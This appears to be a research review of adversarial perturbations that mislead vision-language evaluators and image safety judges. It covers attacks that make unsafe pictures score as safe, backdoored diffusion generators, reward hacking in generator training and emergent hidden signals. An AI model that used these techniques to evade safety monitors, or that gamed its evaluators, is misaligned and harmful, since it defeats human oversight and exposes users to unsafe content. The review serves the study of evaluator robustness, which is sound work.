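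Size alone may not explain the difference. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes earlier work on open models where neither a larger language model nor a higher-resolution encoder improved resistance to perturbations. It also cites a black-box attack on Google's Bard chatbot that produced wrong image descriptions 22% of the time. Causing a wrong description is a much weaker form of control than dictating the model's answer.

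## How a perturbation could get into a generator's output

In most experiments so far, researchers altered a finished picture themselves. A generator's output could also contain a perturbation because someone had tampered with the generator. Researchers have demonstrated this too, though the clearest case fooled an image classifier and not a vision-language model. Even without an attacker, a generator might learn to produce perturbations if its developers trained it to score well with an evaluator. Ordinary training of this kind often does damage that people can see or hear, but nobody appears to have shown it producing an imperceptible perturbation.

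### Altering the file after generation

To mislead an evaluator by altering a finished file, an attacker needs the evaluator's weights, a surrogate model, or a long series of the evaluator's answers. They also need a chance to substitute the altered file before the evaluator sees the original, which may be harder to get. A ChatGPT user cannot alter a picture before OpenAI has checked it. An attacker does have that chance when one service generates the file and another reviews it, for example when someone posts a generated video on a social network or enters pictures in a benchmark with an automated judge.

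An attacker with the weights has a large advantage over one who sees only scores. For a small change δ to an image v, the evaluator's score s changes by approximately

s(v + δ) − s(v) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for the i-th input value. The weights give the attacker every entry at once. With only the score, they learn the total for the change they tried but not which values contributed to it. For a picture of the size that LLaVA-1.5 accepts, measuring the entries one at a time would take 338,689 queries (one for the original and one for each value), and the entries would shift as soon as the picture changed. More economical methods exist, but each query still returns a single number. If the evaluator answers only "safe" or "unsafe", most small changes leave the answer as it was and reveal very little.

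In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) tried both kinds of attack on SSL-MOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted rating rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure of the speech got worse. The attack that used gradients succeeded on 99.9% of recordings, and the one that used only scores succeeded on about 23%, with wide variation between training runs. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the two attacks changed the sound in different ways.

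The score-only attacker, a small network trained by trial and error, could learn to choose 128 numbers for a whole recording but learned nothing when it had to choose a separate set for each short slice of time. Scores can still be enough to fool a weak evaluator. The same method succeeded on 90% of recordings against a predictor called NISQA and on 6% against another called UTMOS.

### Training or steering a generator with gradients

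Someone needs a generator's weights and the gradients of the evaluator or of a surrogate to alter the generator so that it produces misleading pictures directly. If they publish the altered generator, people who download it may not know that anything is wrong.

Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, used the gradients of an image classifier to alter Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator. Each altered version was meant to make the classifier misidentify one kind of object. The classifier recognised 90% of the original generator's pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, but only 3% of those from the version targeting tench. Its accuracy on most other objects hardly changed. The method worked much less well on some targets. For French horns, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

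Beerens and Higham describe the altered generators' pictures as indistinguishable from the original's, but they measured quality with an automatic statistic, not with human viewers. They also limited how much the generator's weights could change, but not how much the pixels could, so the pictures have no budget ε in the usual sense. Their result shows that a generator can learn to mislead a classifier while its pictures still look normal, but not whether the same approach would work on a vision-language evaluator.

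An attacker who runs the generator can also steer it without changing its weights. Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. *MIRA* (2025) describes methods that use gradients to find starting noise that leads to a high-scoring picture. Limiting how much the noise can change offers little protection, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture.

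Developers use evaluator gradients for legitimate training too. If x is the generator's output and θ stands for its weights, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂θ = ∂s/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

The first factor measures how each pixel affects the score, and the second measures how each weight affects the pixels. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), this makes training more efficient but increases the risk of high-scoring, low-quality pictures.

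In practice the damage has usually been easy to notice. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) reports drastic artefacts that raised the score considerably. In *VARD* (2025), training of this kind without a penalty for departing from the original generator ended in noise that looked like texture. For *CoRe* (2026), researchers trained a video generator on a loss computed from a fixed evaluator's output. The videos began to blur by about step 15 and had grid-like artefacts by step 24. In another run, which added a term to keep the generator close to real videos, the score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while an automatic measure of motion fell from 68 to 28.

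The effect in speech can be subtler. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, trained a speech generator through the gradients of a model that recognises emotion. Listeners rated its speech as more expressive than that of a version trained only on recorded examples, but less natural (3.61 out of 5, against 3.72). The researchers attributed the lower naturalness score to mouth clicks and harsh consonants that had misled the emotion model. The margins of error for naturalness overlap, so the listening test is only weak evidence of harm.

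These cases suggest that gradients alone do not keep the changes hidden. Beerens and Higham deliberately kept their generators close to the original, while the other experiments mostly let the generator change in whatever way raised the score.

### Training on the score alone

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer needs only the evaluator's scores. The generator produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method gives output i the weight

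Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

where rᵢ is its score. With 16 outputs, training receives 16 numbers, which do not identify the pixels responsible. It can strengthen only differences that already occur among the outputs. Colours and layouts vary a great deal from one picture to the next, but a particular pattern across hundreds of thousands of pixels is very unlikely to turn up by chance. This probably explains why such training tends to exaggerate visible features that the evaluator overrates, a problem known as reward hacking or reward over-optimisation.

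Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, studied the problem in FLUX.1, an open image generator, after reinforcement learning on a score for legible lettering. The score, which came from a model that reads text in images, rose from 0.58 to 0.95 out of 1. The researchers asked 21 people to compare pictures from the original generator, two stages of this training and the researchers' own rival method. People chose the original as the best in general quality 33.1% of the time, and the most heavily trained version 8.1% of the time. They mostly rated the trained versions as tied on text accuracy, although the automatic scores differed.

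The cause was visible in the pictures. The text-reading model gave low scores to slanted words that people could read, so large upright letters reliably scored well. In one case, a map became a giant banner with none of its map features left. The human comparison used only 20 sets of images, and the researchers had their own method to promote, but other groups have found similar problems.

Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on speech in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*. They trained separate versions of Qwen3-TTS, an open speech generator, each on a different automatic quality score. Thirty people made 300 comparisons between the versions' recordings. The researchers converted these into Elo ratings, in which a higher number means that listeners preferred a version more often.

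| Score used in training | Score before and after | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 2098 ± 101 |
| SCOREQ | −4.71 → −0.19 | 1675 ± 115 |
| UTMOSv2 | 3.61 → 4.07 | 1915 ± 109 |
| DNSMOS | 3.51 → 3.71 | 2010 ± 98 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.68 → 4.82 | 2115 ± 94 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.60 → 0.69 | 2125 ± 95 |

The SCOREQ version did far worse with listeners, even though its score approached the best possible value. It fell 423 points below the original, which on the usual Elo scale means that people would prefer the original about 92% of the time. Its recordings had degenerated into audible padding, despite a penalty for departing from the original generator. But training on DNSMOS or Distill-MOS did no clear harm, so a rising score does not prove hacking. The combination, which included a check that the words were intelligible, also did well.

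Faults survive this kind of training partly because evaluators often fail to penalise them. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on several scores and found distorted objects and duplicated limbs with all of them. They also gave the evaluators 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such a fault. HPS, an evaluator trained on human preferences, scored the faulty picture higher in 94 pairs, so it did little better than chance.

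Other evaluators overrate different features. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that images became severely over-saturated from about step 160 of training on a version of HPS. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), training led the generator to add unrequested people and drift towards an animation style.

The example closest to an attack on a vision-language model comes from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The researchers trained a generator to draw a requested number of animals and used a vision-language model to score the pictures. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and the vision-language model accepted it. Nobody designed this trick, but unlike an imperceptible perturbation, the writing was visible to people.

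Training on a model's verdicts also seems to have worked in some cases. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) used three vision-language models to judge videos by majority vote. Human judges agreed with the majority verdict on 88.2% of the videos before reinforcement learning and 88.7% after it. However, the trained model wrote code that drew the animations, so it had much less control over individual pixels than an image generator has.

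### Could a generator do this unprompted?

The best evidence that hidden signals can emerge in training comes from an older kind of image generator. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained two networks together. One, F, turned an aerial photograph x into a map, and the other, G, turned the map back into a photograph. Training pushed the maps to look realistic and also tried to minimise the difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction:

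‖G(F(x)) − x‖

An ordinary map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, too much for a perfect reconstruction. G could still restore a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a map that looked solid grey in that spot, because F had encoded the missing details in a faint, fine pattern across the map. Adding random noise to the map with a typical size of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the reconstruction almost as badly as stronger noise did. The hidden code emerged without the researchers asking for it, because it reduced the training loss. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes the same kind of signal in generated images of cell nuclei, and a filter that removes it.

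CycleGAN differs from a generator under review in two important ways. F received gradients through G, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a generator no gradients from its evaluator. G was also learning at the same time as F, and Chu and colleagues found that G became easier to influence as training went on. They describe it as cooperating in an attack on itself. A fixed evaluator does not adapt to the generator in this way.

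There is still reason to take the hypothesis seriously. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as related to adversarial vulnerability. In its experiments, smoothing the evaluator's score to make it less sensitive to small input changes reduced the hacking, which suggests that some of the hacking depended on such changes. But the training used gradients, and the damage without smoothing was visible.

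Alavi and Williamson's score-only attacks come closer to ordinary training. When they attacked SSL-MOS, two other quality predictors rated the successful changes as marginal. A system can therefore find fairly subtle changes from scores alone, at least when its designers build it for that purpose and fix the size of the change in advance. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so nobody knows how many of the changes were inaudible.

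Training a generator to avoid visible faults might also favour hidden ones. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a penalty for the hacking behaviours that the developers had observed. If a generator can no longer raise its score with oversaturated colours or giant letters, any remaining shortcuts may be harder to see. The developers also train their evaluator on images with added random pixel noise, to make it less sensitive to fine detail. That might help, although training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on perturbations chosen to mislead.

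The absence of a demonstrated case is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these studies looked for damage that people could notice. Training a generator on Distill-MOS, for instance, slightly raised its Distill-MOS score but left listeners' ratings about the same. The speech may have improved too little for 300 comparisons to detect, or the generator may have learned to make a small inaudible change that raises the score. Researchers could test for such a change by removing very fine detail from outputs made before and after training. If the later outputs lost much more of their score, and people could not tell the filtered versions from the unfiltered ones, the generator would probably have learned to exploit something that only the evaluator responds to.

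## What perturbations do to the scores of image judges

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues used a benchmark called RobustMLLMJudge to measure how far perturbations in a picture move an evaluator's verdict. They ran 11 scoring protocols, six for quality and five for safety, on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The quality judges compared 750 pictures from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, with the prompts used to generate them. The safety judges scored 750 unsafe pictures.

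All scores were on a scale from 0 to 100, the perturbation budget was 8/255, and the main attack was white-box. The effects were weaker on larger models and on closed models.

### Unsafe pictures with safe scores

The table shows average safety scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A higher score means that the judge rated the picture as safer. Random noise served as a control, to check whether any small change would have the same effect.

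| Safety protocol | Original | With random noise | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 46.5 | 45.0 | 86.2 |
| Several yes-or-no questions about the whole picture | 32.1 | 29.5 | 60.2 |
| Policy split into small questions | 81.8 | 82.1 | 98.7 |
| Brief rating | 27.9 | 33.1 | 83.3 |
| Rating with a full policy in the prompt | 11.2 | 11.3 | 54.9 |

The perturbation raised all five averages by 16.8 to 55.4 points, while noise moved them by at most 5.2. Every protocol used the same altered pictures, so the attacker did not need a new perturbation for each prompt. On another collection of 1,000 unsafe pictures, the brief rating rose from 9.5 to at least 73.9 under each of three versions of the attack, while noise raised it by less than one point.

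Wang and colleagues also adapted four attacks from earlier work. Three never raised a Qwen safety score by more than seven points, which is not much more than noise did. The fourth raised the brief rating by 20.9 points but the several-question score by only 1.2. A company that tested its judge with only the weaker attacks would have thought it fairly robust.

Quality scores from the same model rose by 8.7 to 14.3 points, while noise changed them by less than one point. The increases were smaller than for safety partly because the original pictures already scored between 75 and 88. A larger budget would not have added much, since the gains levelled off above about 12/255 on the four quality protocols that Wang and colleagues checked.

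### Whether the scoring method matters

The brief rating changed most on Qwen2.5-VL, but on LLaVA-1.5 it was among the steadiest safety scores, rising only from 78.1 to 80.3. The rating with a full policy rose from 71.3 to 77.2. LLaVA-1.5's scores changed most when it answered yes-or-no questions about the whole picture, rising from 40.1 to 64.8 with several questions and from 62.3 to 83.4 with one.

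LLaVA-1.5's steady ratings don't show that it is a good judge. It gave unaltered unsafe pictures more than 70 points, so an attacker had little reason to alter them. Its quality ratings also seem to depend little on the picture. When Wang and colleagues blurred the images, its three quality ratings changed by less than a point, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell by 7 to 12 points. This may also be why perturbations had little effect on LLaVA-1.5's ratings.

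Splitting a policy into small questions produced the smallest rise on Qwen2.5-VL, but the unsafe pictures started at 81.8 under this protocol and could rise by only 18.2 points. The perturbation achieved about 93% of that possible rise, a larger share than under any other safety protocol. The starting score may be high because of how such protocols combine their answers, since a single wrong "no" can clear a picture.

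Using small questions did protect the score on LLaVA-1.5. It rose only from 59.6 to 60.6, although it could have risen by 40 points, and ordinary blurring raised it more than the perturbation did. However, this result comes from one model, and small questions did not protect the two quality protocols that use them. Their scores rose by 14.3 and 8.7 points on Qwen2.5-VL and by 10.7 and 9.2 on LLaVA-1.5.

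The largest quality gain was 35.6 points, on LLaVA-1.5 with a single yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues fitted their attack most closely to that protocol and one of the small-question protocols, so the results on those two probably overstate the effect on a protocol the attacker had not prepared for.

### From a higher score to a missed flag

A reviewer needs to know how many unsafe pictures pass, which can't be determined from an average score alone. If the service flags every picture that scores below a threshold τ, the missed-flag rate is the share of unsafe pictures that score τ or more. An average of 50 could mean that every picture scored 50, or that half scored 0 and half scored 100.

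The average m does set limits on that share:

(m − τ) / (100 − τ) ≤ missed-flag rate ≤ m / τ

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For example, with the brief rating on Qwen2.5-VL and a threshold of 50, the original unsafe pictures averaged 27.9, so at most 55.8% of them could have passed. The perturbed ones averaged 83.3, so at least 66.6% must have passed. The perturbation therefore raised the share of unsafe pictures that passed by at least 10.8 percentage points, and probably by much more.

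The averages are weaker evidence for the rating with a full policy. At the same threshold, up to 22.4% of the original pictures could have passed, and the new average of 54.9 implies only that at least 9.8% of the perturbed ones did. The share that passed very likely rose, but the averages don't prove it. At a threshold of 90, they don't prove a rise for the brief rating either.

The right threshold for a real service also depends on how harmless pictures score, because the service wants to let those through. The benchmark's safety averages cover only unsafe pictures, so it is hard to compare protocols by how many points their scores moved. If unsafe pictures average 81.8 under the small-question protocol, the threshold must be near the top of the scale to catch most of them. A rise to 98.7 could then let through more unsafe pictures than the rise from 11.2 to 54.9 under the full policy.

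Perturbations can also hide pictures from a reviewer who sets no threshold and instead checks the pictures with the lowest safety scores first. A perturbation that raises a picture's score moves it towards the back of the queue, and the reviewer may never reach it.

### Judges trained for safety

Some developers train a vision-language model further to specialise in safety. Wang and colleagues tested two such judges, PerspectiveVision and LLaVA-Reward, on the same 750 unsafe pictures. They made the perturbations on general models from the same families, without using the specialised judges' weights. PerspectiveVision's average score still rose from 26.5 to 60.7, and LLaVA-Reward's from 34.8 to 61.7. Noise raised the averages by 2.9 and 1.9 points.

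We can probably also work out PerspectiveVision's missed-flag rate from its average scores. All seven averages that Wang and colleagues report for it correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 750, as we would expect if it gave each picture either 0 or 100. If so, it passed 199 of the unsafe pictures in their original form, 221 with noise and 455 with the perturbation.

Two years earlier, *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reported how often Meta's own safety model missed harmful content under attack. Unlike PerspectiveVision, this model was attacked directly, in a test on 100 harmful conversations that included a picture. When it judged the user's request, changes of up to 8/255 to the picture raised the share it wrongly called safe from 21% to 70%. When it judged the assistant's written reply, the share rose only from 6% to 22%, and to 27% when the picture could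 change without limit.

Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model relying mainly on the text of the reply, which the attacker had not altered. An evaluator of generated pictures has less information beyond the image itself. It may have access to the prompt, but a harmless prompt can still produce a harmful picture.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) measured how often perturbations changed the verdicts of seven open classifiers, with a budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. It tested each classifier only on pictures that classifier had judged correctly, and random noise left at least 94.5% of those verdicts unchanged. Under a standard gradient attack, five smaller classifiers kept at most 0.3% of their correct verdicts. A LLaVA model kept 71% on pictures from the web and 59% on AI-generated ones, though another attack cut both figures to about 46%. The sample included safe pictures, so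 some of the changed verdicts may have been false alarms rather than missed unsafe pictures.

Verdicts tended to change on pictures that the classifiers had judged with less confidence. This could matter for reviewing generated images, because four of the smaller classifiers were generally less confident about AI-generated pictures than about those from the web.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that perturbations can also cause the opposite error, making safety models flag harmless pictures.

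### Mistakes that need no hidden perturbation

Edits that anyone would notice can also mislead image judges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, built a test called FRAME from 500 DALL-E 3 pictures. They deliberately made many of the pictures differ from their prompts, for example by showing four flamingos in a rainforest when the prompt asked for three in a meadow. Eight models then scored how well each picture matched its prompt, with and without edits such as added text, boxes around objects, black borders or extra brightness.

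Writing the whole prompt across the picture was the most effective edit. It raised GPT-4.1's average scores by 4% to 7%, depending on the subject, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's by 39% to 110%. Drawing boxes around the objects in indoor scenes raised GPT-4o's average from 1.14 to 2.05. None of these edits made the picture match the prompt better. Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes hardly helped. Black borders raised GPT-4.1-mini's average by 10.1% with that instruction and 10.4% without it.

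The evidence for milder edits is weaker. Hwang and colleagues counted an edit as successful for a subject if the average score rose at all. By that measure, edits succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 68% on GPT-4o, but random changes in the average score would produce a success rate of about 50%.

Wang and colleagues tried three of these edits (added text, boxes and borders) with Hwang and colleagues' scoring prompt, and scores changed by less than one point out of 100 on both of their models. The two results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues' added text was translucent, and their pictures already scored above 80, while many of the FRAME pictures were poor matches whose scores had plenty of room to rise. If the difference in starting scores explains the results, visible edits most help the bad pictures that an evaluator is supposed to catch.

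Judges also miss obvious errors in pictures that nobody has altered to raise their scores. Khan and colleagues measured this with FOCUS, their benchmark of deliberately added errors, which includes pictures for 750 prompts. They counted an error as missed if the judge gave the flawed picture the same score as the good one or, in side-by-side comparisons, failed to choose the good one. The table shows the range of miss rates across the four models they tested.

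| How the judge worked | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Scored one picture, with a plain prompt | 46–55% |
| Scored one picture, with a marking guide | 46–56% |
| Scored one picture, with a list of qualities to check | 33–47% |
| Compared two pictures, with a plain prompt | 32–36% |
| Compared two pictures, with a list of qualities to check | 18–26% |

The list of qualities helped in both settings, but the marking guide alone did not. The models had the most trouble with violations of physics or common sense. Allowing more reasoning did not reliably help, and a medium allowance worked better than a high one when the models scored single images.

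Even these figures may overstate the judges' ability to detect errors. Khan and colleagues also made harmless edits that should not have changed the scores. With the plain prompt, the judges changed their scores for 32% to 45% of these edits, compared with 45% to 54% of the real errors. Some of the apparent detections may therefore be ordinary variation in scoring. In side-by-side comparisons with a list of qualities to check, the judges also preferred the original to an equally good edited version more than 80% of the time.

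With miss rates this high, an attacker may not need to alter any pixels. They could generate many pictures and submit one that the evaluator misjudges. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) describes a similar effect in an experiment without an attacker. A vision-language model picked the best of 16 pictures, and three other vision-language judges then checked the picks. All three passed a far larger share of the wrong picks than of the wrong pictures from a generator trained by reinforcement learning. One of the three judges came from a different model family than the model that picked the pictures.

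## Why a perturbation made on one model misleads another

An attacker without access to an evaluator's internals makes the perturbation on a surrogate, usually an open model, and relies on it to mislead the evaluator too. In published tests, such attacks have ranged from failing on every picture to succeeding on more than three quarters of them. Much of this difference comes from what the attacker wants the evaluator to do.

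### How a false scene carries over

Suppose the attacker wants a picture v, of the man with the open wound, to pass as a picture w, of a garden party. They change v until the surrogate's vision encoder, f, gives it nearly the same vector as w:

maximise similarity(f(v + δ), f(w)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The evaluator has its own encoder, g, which the attacker cannot use in this calculation. The attack transfers if the same change to the pixels also moves g's encoding of the picture towards its encoding of the garden party.

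There is good reason to expect a perturbation made on one encoder to mislead another. Developers train many encoders on large collections of captioned pictures, so different encoders learn to place pictures with similar content close together. If two encoders have learned to recognise a garden party partly from the same faint pixel patterns, a perturbation that adds those patterns will mislead both. This explanation applies Ilyas and colleagues' account to encoders and is consistent with Crawford and colleagues' tests on copies of one network.

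Perturbations transfer less well between networks with different designs. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made perturbations of up to 16/255 on the image classifier ResNet-50 and tested them on other classifiers. A standard attack that took many small steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures. It fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%. It fooled a vision transformer, which divides pictures into patches as LLaVA-1.5's encoder does, on only 7.5%.

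An attack that took one large step succeeded much less often than the longer search against ResNet-50 (49.2%) but more often against VGG-16 (54.6%). The longer search had probably exploited quirks of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 lacked. A more elaborate method, designed to transfer between models, raised the success rates to 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer.

### Measuring how alike two models are

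Researchers cannot compare two encoders' vectors number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and the same position may represent different things in each. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing which pictures each encoder treats as similar.

Both encoders process the same n pictures. The researchers put one encoder's vectors into a matrix X, with a row for each picture, and the other's into a matrix Y. They subtract the average from every column, then calculate

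CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ᵀ means that rows and columns change places, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent form is easier to interpret. Let K = XXᵀ, a table in which the entry Kᵢⱼ measures how closely the first encoder associates pictures i and j, and let L = YYᵀ be the same table for the second encoder. Then

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

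with the sums running over all pairs of pictures. The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

For example, suppose an encoder gives each picture a single number: 1 for a wound, 1 for a bandaged arm and −2 for a sailing boat. A second encoder gives them −3, −3 and 6. The numbers differ, but both encoders group the wound with the bandaged arm, and their CKA is 1. A third encoder gives 1, −2 and 1, which groups the wound with the boat, and its CKA with the first is only 0.25.

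*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two public CLIP encoders with those of the encoders in two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Some pairs of earlier layers were more alike than the final ones, but most previous attacks had used only the surrogate's final layer. Nie and colleagues concluded that those attacks had fitted the surrogate too closely, and designed their own to use more of what the models share.

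CKA is only indirect evidence about transfer. Nie and colleagues calculated it from ordinary photographs, and two encoders could group those in the same way but react differently to tiny changes in the pixels. The researchers caution that a high CKA does not establish that an attack will transfer. Comparing two surrogates with two other models also cannot show whether more similar models are generally easier to fool.

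### Commercial models that describe the wrong scene

The attack itself is stronger evidence. Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures and optimised the perturbations on three public CLIP encoders. They queried the commercial models only after finishing the perturbations. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. Success rates ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok 4.3.

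At least four of the ten models have public weights, though the attack did not use those weights. Some were also smaller versions from their families, such as a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the attack also worked on larger closed models, including GPT-5.5, where it succeeded 64% of the time without extended reasoning.

The average success rate on six of the ten models fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255, the limit Wang and colleagues used in their tests of image judges. At 8/255, the rate ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. Each model's rate at that budget is a whole percentage, so the rates may come from only about 100 pictures.

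Nie and colleagues asked each commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted the attack as a success if the rating was above 0.5. The rater's instructions were to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. An attack could therefore succeed even if the commercial model did not describe the target accurately. When they raised the threshold towards 0.9, success rates on many models fell almost to zero.

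Some descriptions mixed the two scenes. Given a picture of a motorboat perturbed to resemble sheep in a field, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Qwen 3.5 called the same picture digitally manipulated. A mixed description might still mention the violation the attacker wanted to hide.

Perturbations that made a model see a false scene also worked when the question changed. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about 300 pictures, and average accuracy was 60.7% on the originals and 16.1% on the altered versions. A model that mistakes a street for a marina will answer most questions about it wrongly, however they are worded. By contrast, perturbations meant to force an exact sentence often failed when the question changed, even on the model used for the optimisation.

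In a moderation test, Nie and colleagues found that such perturbations could also make frontier commercial models judge unsafe pictures to be safe.

### Jailbreaks that stay on one model

Two years earlier, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) had reported a much more reassuring result for a different kind of attack. The researchers tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built themselves. They optimised each image to make a model give useful answers to many different harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and helpful the answers were.

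The pictures always worked on the model they were made for but hardly ever on another, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Optimising one picture against eight models at once jailbroke all eight about as quickly as optimising against a single model, but the picture did not jailbreak any model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for pairs of models similar enough for transfer to work. They took four models that started from identical weights and differed only in whether their training included extra data. A picture made on one of these raised the harmfulness ratings of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. They also made a picture on a model early in its training and tried it on later versions. On a version with three times as much training, the rating was about 40%, not far above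 the roughly 30% without an attack.

Transfer became strong only when the researchers optimised a picture against eight models closely related to the target. Even then, it failed if the target had gone through an additional training stage, in which developers adjust the projection between the encoder and the language model before training the two together. The projection's weights may therefore matter a great deal, although the researchers could not say exactly what makes two models similar enough for transfer.

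They also stressed that they were not ruling out transferable attacks. In earlier work, for example, Qi and colleagues' images made other models' output more toxic but did not fully jailbreak them.

### Scores that rise on related models

Wang and colleagues' attack targets an image judge's score, and its results fall between these extremes. Perturbations made on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 raised all six quality scores from the 13-billion-parameter version, by 1.4 to 13.4 points out of 100. Perturbations made on a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL raised the scores from the 32-billion-parameter version by 3.6 to 11.4 points. Random noise changed the larger models' scores by at most 1.2 points.

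The perturbations transferred somewhat beyond a single model family. Pictures perturbed on LLaVA-1.5 scored 6.9 points higher on VQAScore, an evaluator that uses a different language model. Both models use CLIP encoders, which may explain part of the effect.

The result on GPT-5 was much weaker. Perturbations made on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model raised GPT-5's three quality scores by 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points. Wang and colleagues call the transfer to closed models "robust", but these gains do not support that description for GPT-5. The researchers did not compare the perturbations with random noise on GPT-5, and on the Qwen model noise alone had raised one of the same scores by 0.8 points. GPT-5 gave the original pictures average scores of only 79 to 84, which left room for larger gains.

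### Why the three kinds of result differ

A false scene probably transfers best because every general vision-language model has to recognise scenes. An attacker who gets several encoders to mistake a wound for a garden party is relying on a kind of scene that the evaluator was also trained to recognise.

Developers do not train models to obey harmful requests when a certain pattern appears in a picture, so a jailbreak picture has to produce vectors that happen to have this effect on one language model after passing through one projection. Another model with the same encoder can respond differently to those vectors. This would also explain why Bailey and colleagues' forced sentences did not transfer.

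A judge's score depends on what it recognises in the picture and how it turns that into a number. To raise a quality score, the attacker has to keep the scene and make it appear to match the prompt more closely. This change is subtler than replacing one scene with another, and it may depend more on the particular judge. To raise a safety score, hiding the forbidden content may be enough.

GPT-5's steady quality scores are therefore weak evidence that it would be a robust safety evaluator. If this explanation is right, a safety evaluator that describes a picture before applying a policy is exposed to the kind of attack that transfers best.

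The explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it while holding everything else equal. Wang and colleagues used one surrogate and a budget of 8/255 in the GPT-5 test, while Nie and colleagues used three surrogates and 16/255 for their main results. The number of surrogates is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because when Nie and colleagues used fewer encoders at 16/255, the average success rate on six commercial models stayed at or above 60%. They did not report results for one encoder at 8/255.

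### How quickly the numbers age

Success rates on commercial models can go out of date within a year or so. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). Nie and colleagues later tested both that method and their own on newer models. All the figures below are for a budget of 16/255.

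| Company | 2025 method, older model | 2025 method, newer model | 2026 method, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% (GPT-4o) | 29.1% (GPT-5.4) | 77.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 78% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 38.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Anthropic | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 42.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 81.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The test conditions also changed. Li and colleagues counted a similarity rating above 0.3 as a success, while Nie and colleagues required more than 0.5. The main results from 2025 were based on 100 pictures, and those from 2026 were based on 1,000.

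The lower threshold made the 2025 rates higher than they would have been under a stricter test. In a separate check, Li and colleagues listed the main keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the altered pictures, but every keyword for only 13%.

However, the change of threshold cannot explain the whole fall on OpenAI's models. On GPT-5.4, the 2025 method produced an average similarity of 0.325, with 29.1% of the pictures above 0.5. Those pictures contribute at least 0.146 to the average. With the remaining 0.179 or so, at most another 60% of the pictures could score above 0.3, for a total of about 89%. Reaching that total would require nearly every rating to be just above one of the two thresholds or exactly zero, so the true share was probably much lower.

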